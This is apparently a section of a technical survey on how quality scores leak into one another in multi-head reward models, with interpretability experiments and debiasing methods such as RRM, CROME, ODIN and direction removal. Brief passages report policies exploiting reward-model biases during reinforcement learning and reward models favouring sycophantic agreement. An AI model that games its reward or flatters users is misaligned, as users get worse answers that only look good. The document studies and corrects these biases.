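None of MRMBench's six tasks changes one quality while holding the others fixed. Correctness and helpfulness are closely correlated in HelpSteer, so a probe could do well on correctness by detecting helpfulness. The benchmark therefore tests whether a hidden state contains information related to each quality, but not whether it represents the qualities separately.

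Wang and colleagues also tried to identify which qualities a reward depended on. They grouped hidden states into clusters for each quality and measured how close a new response came to the cluster centres. They took a small distance as a sign that the reward relied on that quality. But the distance calculation doesn't use the reward head's weights, so a response can be close to a harmlessness cluster even when the head gives no weight to harmlessness. The distances may still help identify unfamiliar responses. Discarding responses far from every centre during policy training raised the policy's win rate from 57.4% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number at random gave 54.3%.

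### Separate features in two LLM judges

Haldar and colleagues looked for separate representations of the four SummEval criteria in two LLM judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a very long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. For each criterion, they selected the features that fired disproportionately on summaries the experts had rated well or badly. This left between 42 and 87 features per criterion, compared with about two to six when they shuffled the expert ratings.

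Two criteria will produce somewhat different feature lists by chance, even if the judge treats them identically. To allow for this, Haldar and colleagues split 1,280 summaries into halves, selected features on each half separately, and measured how much of the smaller list appeared in the other. They repeated this 50 times.

| Lists compared, from opposite halves | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
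| Same criterion | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Different criteria | 0.62 | 0.40 |

The judges therefore represent the criteria differently, but with some overlap. In nine of the 12 comparisons between pairs of criteria, the lists shared more features than random draws from the judge's active features would. The shared features could reflect real relationships between the qualities or a halo effect.

The researchers next fitted probes to the expert ratings, using only the selected features. In seven of the eight cases, the probes agreed with the experts better than the judge's own scores did, although the margins for relevance were small. The exception was consistency for Gemma, where the judge's score reached 0.639 and the probe reached 0.557. A probe on 13 surface features of the text reached no more than 0.138, so those features didn't explain the other probes' success. Adding the features selected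 for the other criteria slightly lowered agreement in every case, so the criterion-specific lists contained most of the information useful to the probes.

Fluency had by far the largest gap between the judge's agreement with the experts and the probe's. Gemma's fluency scores agreed with the experts at −0.419 and the probe's at 0.558. But the probe had been trained on expert ratings, while the judge had never seen any. To correct for this, Haldar and colleagues refitted the judge's probabilities for the scores 1 to 5 to those ratings, without using the hidden state. Agreement rose to 0.380, which closed 82% of the gap. For Qwen, the same step closed 71%. Most of the fluency problem was therefore in the readout. The judges scored more harshly than the experts, who gave most summaries full marks, and changing the scale corrected much of the error. The rest of the gap suggests that the hidden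 state contains information the scores left out.

Shared features also did not predict which scores moved together. Gemma's feature lists overlapped most for coherence and relevance, but its scores agreed most for coherence and fluency. Two heads that give similar scores therefore may not share unusually many features.

Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlational, because they didn't alter any features to see whether the scores changed. Published descriptions of Gemma's features mostly concern numbers, code and other topics unrelated to summaries. The judges also had an easier task than a multi-head reward model, because each criterion had its own prompt and the judge could build a new hidden state for it. In a multi-head model, all the heads read the same hidden state. The experiment shows that a large language model can separate criteria when told which one to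 apply, but a shared hidden state may separate them less well.

### Why perpendicular heads can give correlated scores

A tempting shortcut is to compare the heads' weights and treat them as independent if they are perpendicular, meaning that w_j · w_k = 0. That ignores how the hidden features vary together. Let μ be the average hidden state over a set of responses. A response with hidden state h has a score from head j that differs from the head's average by w_j · (h − μ), and any constant in the head cancels out. The covariance between two heads' scores is the average product of these differences:

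Cov(r_j, r_k) = average of [ w_j · (h − μ) ] × [ w_k · (h − μ) ]

Multiplying out the two brackets gives one term for every pair of hidden features a and b:

Cov(r_j, r_k) = Σ_a Σ_b w_ja w_kb × average of [ (h_a − μ_a)(h_b − μ_b) ]

The average at the end is the covariance between features a and b. Collecting all these covariances into a matrix Σ gives

Cov(r_j, r_k) = w_j · Σ w_k

and dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

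w_j · Σ w_k / √[ (w_j · Σ w_j) × (w_k · Σ w_k) ]

In a simple example, the hidden state has two numbers, one for accuracy and one for fluency. Each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The accuracy head has weights (1, 0). The table compares two possible fluency heads.

| Fluency head | Dot product with accuracy head | Correlation between scores | Change in fluency score when only accuracy rises by 1 |
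|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (−0.8, 1) | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The fluency head with weights (0, 1) is perpendicular to the accuracy head, but their scores correlate at 0.8 because the features do. Each head uses only its own feature, so there is no leakage and the correlation is entirely true halo. The head with weights (−0.8, 1) gives a fluency score uncorrelated with accuracy, but only by subtracting 0.8 points for every extra point of accuracy. A developer who removed the correlation this way would create leakage.

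Perpendicular weights don't rule out leakage either. In a real network, an edit to fluency may also change the number that usually tracks accuracy. If such an edit changes the hidden state by (0.3, 1), the accuracy score rises by 0.3 even when the heads are perpendicular. So we can't tell from the high correlation that the independent audit found between ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness scores alone whether the two heads have similar weights or leak into each other.

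Perpendicular heads do give uncorrelated scores when each head's weights are an eigenvector of Σ. Multiplying such weights by Σ only scales them by some factor λ, so the covariance is λ(w_j · w_k), which is zero. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) builds heads this way, using 50 principal components of a reward model's hidden states and their 50 opposites. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that this method computes the covariance matrix from differences between preferred and rejected responses. The guarantee therefore applies to score gaps between the responses in that dataset, not to scores for individual responses or for a policy's new ones. It also doesn't tie any component to a particular attribute. The leading head, for example, follows the majority preference, which may mix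 accuracy with fluency.

Directions in the hidden state are more informative about leakage than the angle between two heads. If two directions have cosine c, a head that ignores one of them can keep at most √(1 − c²) of its response to the other. For the quality directions that Nadaf measured in ArmoRM, that limit is 94% for the least similar pair (a cosine of 0.341) and 30% for the most similar (0.954). Even at 0.954, a head could in principle separate the qualities, but noise would affect its weaker signal more. The overlap is a fault in the representation only if it also appears on matched pairs, which differ in just one quality. Nadaf used ordinary preference pairs, in which several qualities can change at once.

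### Ablation and activation patching

Probes and covariances show what correlates with a score. To find what causes it, researchers change something inside the network and run it again. In ablation, they switch off a neuron by setting its output to zero or to its average value. In activation patching, they overwrite some of the network's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

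A developer could trace a leak by patching, using the answer pairs already made for the leakage matrix. The developer runs the reward model on a plain answer and on a more fluent version with the same facts, then runs the plain answer again with one layer's output replaced by the one saved from the fluent version. If the accuracy score rises by almost as much as the original edit raised it, most of the leak passes through that layer's output. Repeating this for smaller parts of the network narrows the search. The edit may change the number of words, so the developer has to decide which positions in the two texts correspond.

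*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that patching can lead to different conclusions depending on the metric and how the input is corrupted. It also offers tentative evidence that some corruptions push the model into unfamiliar states. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore recommends repeating a patching experiment with other metrics, corruptions, prompts and random seeds, and checking for redundant parts. If two neurons both carry fluency to the accuracy head, switching off only one of them may change nothing.

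Results from Nadaf's software library, reward-lens, show why a calculation that takes less compute can't replace these interventions. The final hidden state is the sum of what each layer adds to it, so the calculation can split a score exactly into one contribution per component. In ArmoRM and in Skywork-Reward, a single-score model, the last feed-forward component was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 preference pairs in every category shown. But on one Skywork pair, patching each of the three largest contributors, which were the last three feed-forward components, had an effect close to zero. The largest patching effect, 30.31 points, came from the first feed-forward component, because every later layer depends on it.

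Across 64 components, the size of a component's contribution and the size of its patching effect had an average rank correlation of −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. Nadaf patched only one pair per category, partly because each pair took about half an hour, so the exact correlations are unreliable. Still, a developer who edited the largest contributor to an accuracy score could easily miss the components that the leak depends on.

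Nadaf also compared the ten largest contributors for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity pairs. The lists overlapped by 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork but only 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM, which Nadaf attributes to ArmoRM's multi-objective design. That explanation is doubtful because ArmoRM's backbone came from a single-score model and stayed frozen, so fitting 19 heads can't have given it specialised components. The difference must come from the direction used to measure contributions or from differences between the two backbones. The library also averages ArmoRM's heads by default, so Nadaf's comparison is between kinds of preference pair, not between heads. We therefore can't tell from it whether the correctness and verbosity heads depend on different parts of the network.

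In another experiment, Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts, added each to the activations in varying amounts, and measured the change in reward. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so if the reward responds to either, adding one should raise it and adding the other should lower it. In Skywork, adding the confidence direction raised the reward by 0.77 per unit, but adding the hedging direction also raised it, by 0.71. In ArmoRM, both raised it by 0.006. The two directions probably share some other quality that raises the reward, so these results don't establish that confidence or hedging was responsible.

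### Shared neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) ran the largest of these experiments on what happens when two goals share a backbone. They started from six small language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2. From each they trained a helpfulness model, a harmlessness model and a mixed model, using the two halves of the public preference dataset HH-RLHF. With three random seeds, this gave 54 reward models, each with a single scalar head. Training updated the whole network.

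Of the test cases that at least one of the two specialists judged correctly, the mixed models also got an average of 62% right on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. This share reached 96% on one set of ordinary instruction-following comparisons but fell to about 24% on some adversarial sets, where the worse answer looks helpful.

Low retention exaggerates the conflict because it counts a success whenever either specialist answers correctly. If both specialists guessed independently between two answers, at least one would be right 75% of the time, and a mixed model that also guessed would retain only half of those successes. Average accuracy shows a smaller loss. The mixed models scored about 50% on the helpfulness tasks, compared with 51% for the helpfulness specialists, and about 61% on the harmlessness tasks, compared with 71% for the harmlessness specialists.

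The loss also seems to depend on model size. On validation data similar to their training data, the mixed versions of the smallest SmolLM2 model scored about six points below the specialists' average, while those of the largest scored only one point below. GPT-2 didn't follow this pattern, since its largest mixed models also did badly. But the SmolLM2 results suggest some of the conflict comes from limited capacity, and the conflict may be weaker in the 8-billion-parameter backbones that developers commonly use.

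Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the neurons behind each goal by taking the 10% that were most active on average for helpful or harmless data. The two specialists' sets overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%, so the specialists' overlap was about 20 percentage points above chance.

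Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off neurons that belonged to only one specialist's set lowered it by at most 1.2 points on either. Part of the difference comes from how many neurons were switched off. If the two sets are the same size, a 50% overlap means there are twice as many shared neurons as neurons unique to either set. That wouldn't by itself explain losses five to eight times as large, but the shared neurons may also be the most active ones, and setting those to zero disturbs the network most.

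The ablations may also have done little more than add noise to the scores. They cut the mixed models' accuracy from 89% to 70% on an easy set of comparisons, but raised it from 21% to 36% on an adversarial set. Random guessing would score 50% on both sets, so noise would move both results toward 50% whatever the neurons represented. The researchers also tried replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros, but abandoned this method because the results were too unstable. In GPT-2 Large, even the zero ablations had little effect.

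Patching gives more specific evidence. For a given input, Tanwar and Atanasova replaced the shared neurons' activations in the mixed model with those from the helpfulness model and, in a separate patch, with those from the harmlessness model. They could do this because all three models came from the same pretrained network, so their neurons correspond. A task scored +1 if the two patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

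| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, baseline for shared | +0.375 | +0.088 |
| Belonging to one specialist only | +0.375 | +0.029 |
| Random, baseline for one specialist only | 0.000 | +0.019 |

On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons pushed the mixed model in opposite directions depending on which specialist supplied their activations, while random neurons tended to push it the same way. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the two goals compete over those neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the score was barely below zero and close to the random baseline, so the evidence for conflict is very weak. The score also measures only the direction of each change, regardless of its size.

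The experiment suggests that a shared backbone can represent two goals in conflicting ways, which would be a fault in the representation. It doesn't directly measure leakage in a multi-head model, because the model tested has one scalar head and therefore no second score for a change to leak into. That model has to resolve every conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in a single number. In a model with two heads, the same neuron could raise the helpfulness score and lower the safety score, which would be correct for a clear answer to a dangerous question.

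Two qualities can share all their neurons without leakage. Suppose two neurons both rise for helpfulness, a pattern of (1, 1), while for harmlessness the first rises and the second falls, a pattern of (1, −1). These patterns are perpendicular, so heads whose weights match them would separate the two qualities perfectly. A multi-head version of the experiment would therefore have to compare patterns across neurons and record how each head's score changes.

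### Finding the source of one leak

None of these experiments traced a measured leak in a multi-head reward model back to the representation or the readout. A developer can start to do this by freezing the backbone and fitting a new accuracy head as a probe. The head is fitted to verified accuracy scores, using responses in which accuracy and fluency are nearly uncorrelated. It then scores held-out pairs from the leakage matrix that differ only in accuracy or only in fluency.

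| How the new head responds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Strongly to accuracy, hardly at all to fluency | The hidden state separates the qualities, and the original head or its labels caused the leak |
| To both | The hidden state mixes the qualities, or the new training set still links them |
| Hardly to either | The hidden state represents accuracy weakly, or the new head had too few examples |

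If the new head doesn't leak, the developer can fit another one to the original accuracy labels for the same responses. If that head leaks, the labels are probably the cause. If it doesn't, the likelier cause is the original training set, where accuracy and fluency may have been correlated strongly enough for the head to use fluency as a proxy for accuracy.

If the new head responds to both qualities, the developer can fit the same kind of probe to earlier layers. The later layers have probably mixed the two qualities if a probe halfway through the network responds only to accuracy but one on the final hidden state also responds to fluency. Patching those layers one at a time can show where the mixing happens. If no layer gives a probe that responds to accuracy alone, the backbone may not represent accuracy separately in a form that a linear head can read.

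The main obstacle is likely to be a shortage of verified labels. The 300 responses suggested for checking a judge's labels are far fewer than the 4,096 weights in a typical head, so the developer would have to penalise large weights heavily or reduce the hidden state to a few dozen features. Haldar and colleagues' probes did about as well with selected features as with all 5,000 or so numbers in the hidden state, but they were trained on 1,280 labelled summaries.

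## Training and correcting a reward model to reduce leakage

To fix a leak at its source, a developer may need to change the training data, the backbone, the heads or the formula that combines their scores. Researchers developed most of the methods below to stop the overall reward in single-score models from depending on length or style, so some need adapting for a model with several heads.

### Adding comparisons that break a correlation

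In ordinary preference data, both responses to a prompt are nearly always on topic. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the chosen responses are longer, a reward model can get 80% of the comparisons right by counting tokens and ignoring the prompt. They also prove that if length and quality were perfectly correlated, a model could not learn from such data whether the labels depended on length or quality.

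RRM adds comparisons that use responses borrowed from other prompts. It shuffles the dataset twice, which gives each prompt four borrowed responses alongside its own chosen and rejected ones. It labels a prompt's own responses as better than any borrowed one, and any two borrowed responses as tied. This makes up to 14 new comparisons for each original one, eight with a winner and six ties. If longer responses won 80% of the original comparisons, they would win only about half of the eight new ones, because a response's length doesn't depend on whether it was borrowed. Over all nine comparisons with a winner, the longer response would win about 53% of the time.

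RRM raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B from 80.6% to 84.2%. It also raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of the resulting policy from 33.5% to 52.5%.

The method treats every quality that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact. Fluency is one of these qualities, so the tie labels would teach a fluency head to ignore it. The labels suit an accuracy head only if the rubric gives no credit for true statements that don't answer the question. Borrowed responses are also easy to reject as off topic, so they don't teach the model to prefer a clumsy true answer to a fluent false one, which is what an accuracy head most needs to learn.

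CROME, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds comparisons closer to that case:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality or relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse, and the better version wins.
3. The same two versions, and the original answer pairs, appear again under an unrelated question, where they tie.
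4. A plain reward model scores the new pairs, and training keeps only those it gets wrong or is unsure about.

The ties matter because an edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. The label on the edited pair then gives length some of the credit for clarity, and the tie under an unrelated question takes it away. With Δ as the gap between two scores, the loss is

L = − Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

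where the first sum covers comparisons with a winner and the second covers ties. The researchers set λ to 1. A tie costs 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they are two points apart.

The table gives RewardBench accuracy for models built on Gemma-2-9B. A pairwise model reads both responses together and picks one.

| Training | Pairwise, average | Pairwise, safety | Bradley–Terry, average | Bradley–Terry, hard chat |
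|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.2 | 77.5 | 79.1 | 58.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 74.7 | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| CROME | 87.8 | 87.1 | 85.5 | 65.8 |

Both methods raised the average scores, but RRM lowered the pairwise model's safety accuracy, and with Bradley–Terry models, CROME did worse than RRM on hard chat comparisons. Of the CROME variants, the one trained without ties scored lowest on both RewardBench and reWordBench, which tests models on reworded and cluttered inputs. Ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while ties made by rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content worked best on reWordBench. CROME's supporting theorem assumes that changing a real quality never changes an artifact, although the paper acknowledges that it can.

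RRM and CROME both train a single score. For a multi-head model, the verified pairs from a leakage matrix can supply a separate target for each head:

L = L_reg + λ Σ_pairs Σ_k ( r_k(x, y′) − r_k(x, y) − d_k )²

Here y′ is the edited response and d_k is the verified change in attribute k, which is zero for every attribute the edit did not change. If the backbone is frozen, each pair adds one row to the linear regression, with f(x, y′) − f(x, y) as its features and d_k as its target. This extension is untested, but it penalises leakage directly and still lets the fluency head respond to fluency.

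### Recovering the question from the answer

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure how well a small network can recover the question from the answer. Padding and flattery contain little information about the question, so they should contribute little to this measure.

A sparse autoencoder first reduces the answer to its 192 strongest features. A linear decoder then uses them to predict the hidden state that Llama-3-8B produces for the question. The researchers trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models, so that the question would be the main thing the four answers had in common. The squared prediction error, s, is low when an answer closely matches its question. It enters the preference loss with a weight k:

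L = − log σ( (r_c − r_r) + k (s_c − s_r) )

Suppose the reward model gives both answers the same score. The ordinary loss pushes the scores apart with a gradient of 0.5. This gradient rises to 0.73 if the chosen answer matches the question better and the added term is −1, and falls to 0.27 if the rejected answer matches better and the term is +1. The model therefore learns more from preferences for the better-matching answer. The reward model doesn't use the decoder after training.

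In tests, the decoder picked the original answer over a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It picked the human-preferred answer over the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. The measure therefore filters out some artifacts but doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

The method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM on the same data. For a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored slightly higher, 75.5% against 74.5%. Lu and colleagues report results for the best-performing k, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. When they compared longer and shorter rewrites of the same answers, the plain 9-billion-parameter model's preferences split about 75 to 25 between the two lengths, while the new model's split almost evenly.

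Safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.2% in the larger model. A refusal often reveals little about a dangerous question, so the measure penalises it. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term for the roughly 7% of pairs where the chosen answer matches the question much worse than the rejected one does, but this evidently didn't solve the problem. They also warn that the measure may favour answers that are on topic but false. The method could suit a relevance head, but in an accuracy head it might replace leakage from length with leakage from relevance.

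### Sharing a backbone or separating it

Giving each attribute its own backbone prevents the fluency labels from altering the features that the accuracy head uses. Tanwar and Atanasova found evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness compete over shared neurons, which is one reason to consider separate backbones. However, memory use and computing time grow with the number of attributes.

Separate networks can still measure overlapping things. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) uses separate reward models for visual quality, motion and match to the text prompt, but its visual-quality model also assesses how well the video matches the prompt. Restricting a model's input separates attributes more firmly. *Astrolabe* (2026) scores motion on a greyscale copy of the video, so colour cannot affect the motion score. A comparable step for text would be to give the accuracy model a plain list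 of an answer's claims, though the program that extracts the claims could introduce errors.

The best case for sharing comes from SMORM, the method of Zhang and colleagues. Preference data is plentiful and attribute ratings are scarce, so they train a preference head w_S and K attribute heads on the same hidden state f:

L = − log σ( w_S · [ f(x, y_c) − f(x, y_r) ] ) + Σ_k ( w_k · f(x, y) − ℓ_k )²

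The two terms can use different prompts and responses. With Mistral-7B as the base, attribute heads trained alone on HelpSteer2 scored 66.0 on RewardBench and 52.0 on RM-Bench. Joint training with 40,000 preference pairs raised those scores to 79.9 and 64.4. Both benchmark scores are based on the average of the attribute scores, so the gain doesn't show that each head became better at its own attribute.

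Their theorem guarantees that this average is at least c × preference score − ε. If c and ε are both 0.5, a preference score of 4 guarantees an average of at least 1.5. An accuracy score of 0 and a fluency score of 3 would satisfy this, so the theorem sets no minimum for any single head. The proof assumes the link between attribute ratings and overall preference, a bounded hidden state with no redundant features, and the best possible fit for both kinds of head. A halo effect in the ratings would strengthen the link between ratings and preference, so the theorem helps explain why the heads agree but doesn't establish whether their agreement is justified.

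A second theorem predicts that joint training lowers the error of both kinds of head when there is enough data. Error here means distance from the labels, so if the labels contain a halo effect, the model could also become better at reproducing it.

Zhang and colleagues tested small reward models on prompts from a different collection than their training data. They used the models for reinforcement learning and for choosing the best of up to 405 answers (best-of-n selection), then had a larger reward model judge the results. SMORM did best in both tests, even when only its preference head supplied the reward. Averaging the scores of separately trained preference and attribute models required two passes through a network and worked less well. In best-of-n selection, the weak attribute model made the results worse than those of an ordinary preference model. However, the judge was also a reward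 model, trained on the collection that supplied the test prompts, so it may have shared some of the biases that the experiment was meant to expose.

Sharing one model across attributes is a sensible default when ratings are scarce, because there is fairly strong evidence that it improves scores. A separate accuracy model is worth training if the accuracy head still leaks after a refit on clean, balanced data.

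### Summary tokens for separate scores

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep one backbone but control what each score can depend on. Their model, VideoReward, scores visual quality, motion quality and the match between a video and its text prompt. When all three scores come from the last token, a video's visual-quality score can change with the prompt.

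The researchers kept the text prompt from affecting the visual quality and motion scores by changing the order of the input. The video comes first, followed by one special token for visual quality and one for motion, then the prompt, and finally a special token for text alignment. The model computes each score from the hidden state at that score's token. Each token can use only what comes before it, so the prompt can't affect the visual quality and motion tokens.

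This design completely prevents the prompt from leaking into the visual and motion scores. Leakage can still occur in the other direction. The text-alignment token comes after the video, so an attractive picture can raise the text-alignment score. The visual and motion scores can also leak into each other because their tokens use the same video.

Separate tokens made little difference to agreement with human preferences. Excluding ties, accuracy on motion rose from 72.4% to 74.7% and on text alignment from 72.1% to 72.2%, but accuracy on visual quality fell from 76.3% to 75.7%. These figures don't measure leakage, so they don't test the guarantee. A text reward model could similarly keep the question from affecting a fluency score by placing the response first, then a fluency token, then the question. This order couldn't separate fluency from accuracy, because both depend on the response.

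### A length head to throw away

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tackled length with two linear heads on one backbone. The preference loss uses the sum of a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L, and two extra terms push them apart:

L_length = | ρ(r_Q, length) | − ρ(r_L, length)

Here ρ is the correlation across a training batch. Minimising this term moves the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

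This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting policies scored better in evaluations than other policies with answers of the same length. Subtracting a fixed amount per token from an ordinary reward helped less. The researchers note that the relationship between reward and length keeps changing as the policy's answers change, so a penalty that fits the first answers may be wrong for later ones.

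*ODIN* works well for length because a program can count tokens exactly. A similar method for polish would need a reliable polish score, and if that score had its own halo effect, the method could remove part of the accuracy signal. Zhang and colleagues found that using an ODIN reward model did not prevent quality from declining during reinforcement learning on unfamiliar prompts, presumably because length was only one of several things the policy could exploit.

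### Subtracting verbosity and keeping deserved credit

Wang and colleagues corrected ArmoRM's scores after training its heads. Most of the 19 scores were strongly correlated with verbosity, and the gate can't use negative weights to offset this. They therefore replaced each score r_k with r_k − λ r_v, where r_v is the verbosity score, and chose λ to make the correlation with verbosity zero. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, λ follows from setting the covariance to zero:

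Cov(r_k − λ r_v, r_v) = Cov(r_k, r_v) − λ Var(r_v) = 0

λ = Cov(r_k, r_v) / Var(r_v)

ArmoRM follows the same idea but uses rank correlation on the UltraFeedback data. Rank correlation gives no formula for λ, so λ has to be found by numerical search.

Suppose correctness scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, verbosity scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two correlate at 0.6. The covariance is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012 and the variance of verbosity is 0.01, so λ = 0.012 / 0.01 = 1.2. An answer with a correctness score of 0.70 and a verbosity score of 0.80 gets 0.70 − 1.2 × 0.80 = −0.26 after the correction. A shorter answer with scores of 0.65 and 0.60 gets −0.07 and moves ahead. The negative values don't matter, because only the differences affect the ranking.

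Whether the shorter answer should have moved ahead depends on why the scores were correlated. Let true correctness C and verbosity V each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.5, because complete answers often need more words. Compare a clean head with one that leaks 0.3 points per point of verbosity:

| Head | Score | λ | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | C | 0.5 | C − 0.5 V |
| Leaky | C + 0.3 V | 0.8 | C − 0.5 V |

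The correction gives both heads the same faulty score. If a writer adds a missing step that raises correctness by one point and verbosity by two, the corrected score doesn't change, so the answer gets no credit for the step. *ODIN* can cause the same problem, because it is also designed to produce zero correlation.

The right amount to subtract from the leaky head is 0.3, which is the effect that a leakage matrix measures. In the earlier example, a fluency edit moved the accuracy head by 0.25 and the fluency head by 1.04 after subtracting the control row. With both scores divided by their usual spread, the developer can compute

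corrected accuracy = accuracy score − (0.25 / 1.04) × fluency score

A fluency edit now changes the corrected accuracy score by 0.25 − 0.24 × 1.04 ≈ 0. An accuracy edit still changes it by 0.75 − 0.24 × 0.02 ≈ 0.745, almost as much as before. The calculation assumes that the effects are additive and stay the same on new responses. The correction also carries the fluency head's errors into the accuracy score, so anything that wrongly lowers the fluency score would raise the corrected accuracy score.

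### Giving unreliable heads less weight

A developer can also reduce a bad head's influence on the total score. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for safety models whose heads score rules such as avoiding discrimination. They had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten rules, then calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The higher a rule's entropy, the less its ratings tended to agree with human preferences, with a correlation of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another.

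ENCORE therefore sets each weight from the entropy H_k:

w_k = exp(−H_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(−H_j / τ)

The default for τ is 2, which makes the adjustment mild. For example, two heads with entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 get weights of 0.62 and 0.38. On RewardBench's safety tasks, this weighting scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a trained gate. With another backbone, it scored 83.1%, compared with 77.7% for equal weights.

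A head can have low entropy without being good. If it gives every response the same score, it has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, but it can't rank anything. A high-entropy head, which spreads its scores evenly, may still rank the responses perfectly. Li and colleagues offer a theorem in support, but they define a high-entropy rule as one that doesn't rate better responses higher, which assumes the link the theorem needs to explain. The correlations also come from only ten rules, all about safety.

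The method can improve the total score, but it doesn't change what any head measures. If the accuracy head also rewards fluency, giving it a smaller weight reduces its credit for fluency and for real accuracy in the same proportion. A halo effect could even make a head look reliable, because the method compares each head with overall preference.

### Removing a direction after training

Fein and colleagues correct the hidden state itself, without retraining. To remove length bias, they take correct answers in long and short versions and average the final hidden states of each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then subtract the part of each hidden state h that lies along it:

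h′ = h − α (p · h) p

At the usual strength, α = 1, the correction removes the whole component along p. For a linear head, it has the same effect as changing the weights to w′ = w − α (w · p) p, so it adds no computation when the model is in use.

In a multi-head model, the developer should change only the weights of the head that leaks, because removing a fluency direction from the shared hidden state would also remove much of the information the fluency head needs. Suppose an accuracy edit changes the hidden state by (1, 0), a fluency edit changes it by (0.6, 0.8), and the accuracy head has weights (1, 0). The fluency edit then raises the accuracy score by 0.6. Removing the fluency direction from the accuracy head's weights changes them to (0.64, −0.48). The fluency edit now has no effect on the accuracy score, but the accuracy edit raises it by only 0.64 instead of 1. Rescaling the head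 can restore that response to 1, but it also magnifies noise.

Because the long and short answers are both correct, the direction should contain little of the credit that longer answers deserve. On school mathematics problems, the correction narrowed the gap between the models' accuracy on long and short correct answers without lowering accuracy on the short ones. Similar corrections reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. In three of the models, they also reduced position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list.

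The length correction carried over to new material. When the models chose the best of 64 answers to open-ended prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. This test used a new direction built from similar prompts. On mathematics problems, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers' test for acceptable damage allowed up to a five-point drop, which is too lenient for a developer choosing between closely matched models.

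Removing too much can destroy useful information. In one experiment, researchers removed directions linked to stated confidence and measured the correlation between the reward model's preference for high confidence and whether the answer was right. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength but fell to almost zero at 1.5 times that strength. For Skywork-Llama-8B, removal at full strength lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13.

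The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other damage. A single direction for agreement can't represent whether the user is right. Fein and colleagues also consider the preference for particular language models' writing styles too complex for this kind of correction. Developers need new training pairs to correct such biases, and for sycophancy these should include cases where the user is right and cases where the user is wrong.

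### Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

The table uses leakage from fluency into accuracy as the example, except where it names another attribute.

| What the tests found | What to try |
|---|---|
| The accuracy labels move when only the style changes | Replace or correct the labels before changing the model, starting with one judge call per criterion |
| The labels pass, and a new head on the frozen backbone doesn't leak | Refit the accuracy head with edited pairs, or remove the fluency direction from its weights |
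| The new head leaks too, but a probe on an earlier layer doesn't | Retrain the later layers with edited pairs, or attach the accuracy head to the earlier layer |
| No layer gives a probe that separates the qualities | Retrain the whole backbone with edited pairs, or train a separate accuracy model |
| The new head barely responds to accuracy | Add verified accuracy labels first, then try joint training with preference data |
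| The prompt changes a score that shouldn't depend on it | Put that score's token before the prompt |
| Two scores correlate, but the edited pairs show no leakage | Leave the heads alone |
| Each head passes, but the total favours the wrong answers | Change the weights or retrain the gate |

Refitting a head and removing a direction take little enough compute to try together. Refitting should usually come first, because the regression can balance many verified changes at once, while a projection deletes everything along one direction.

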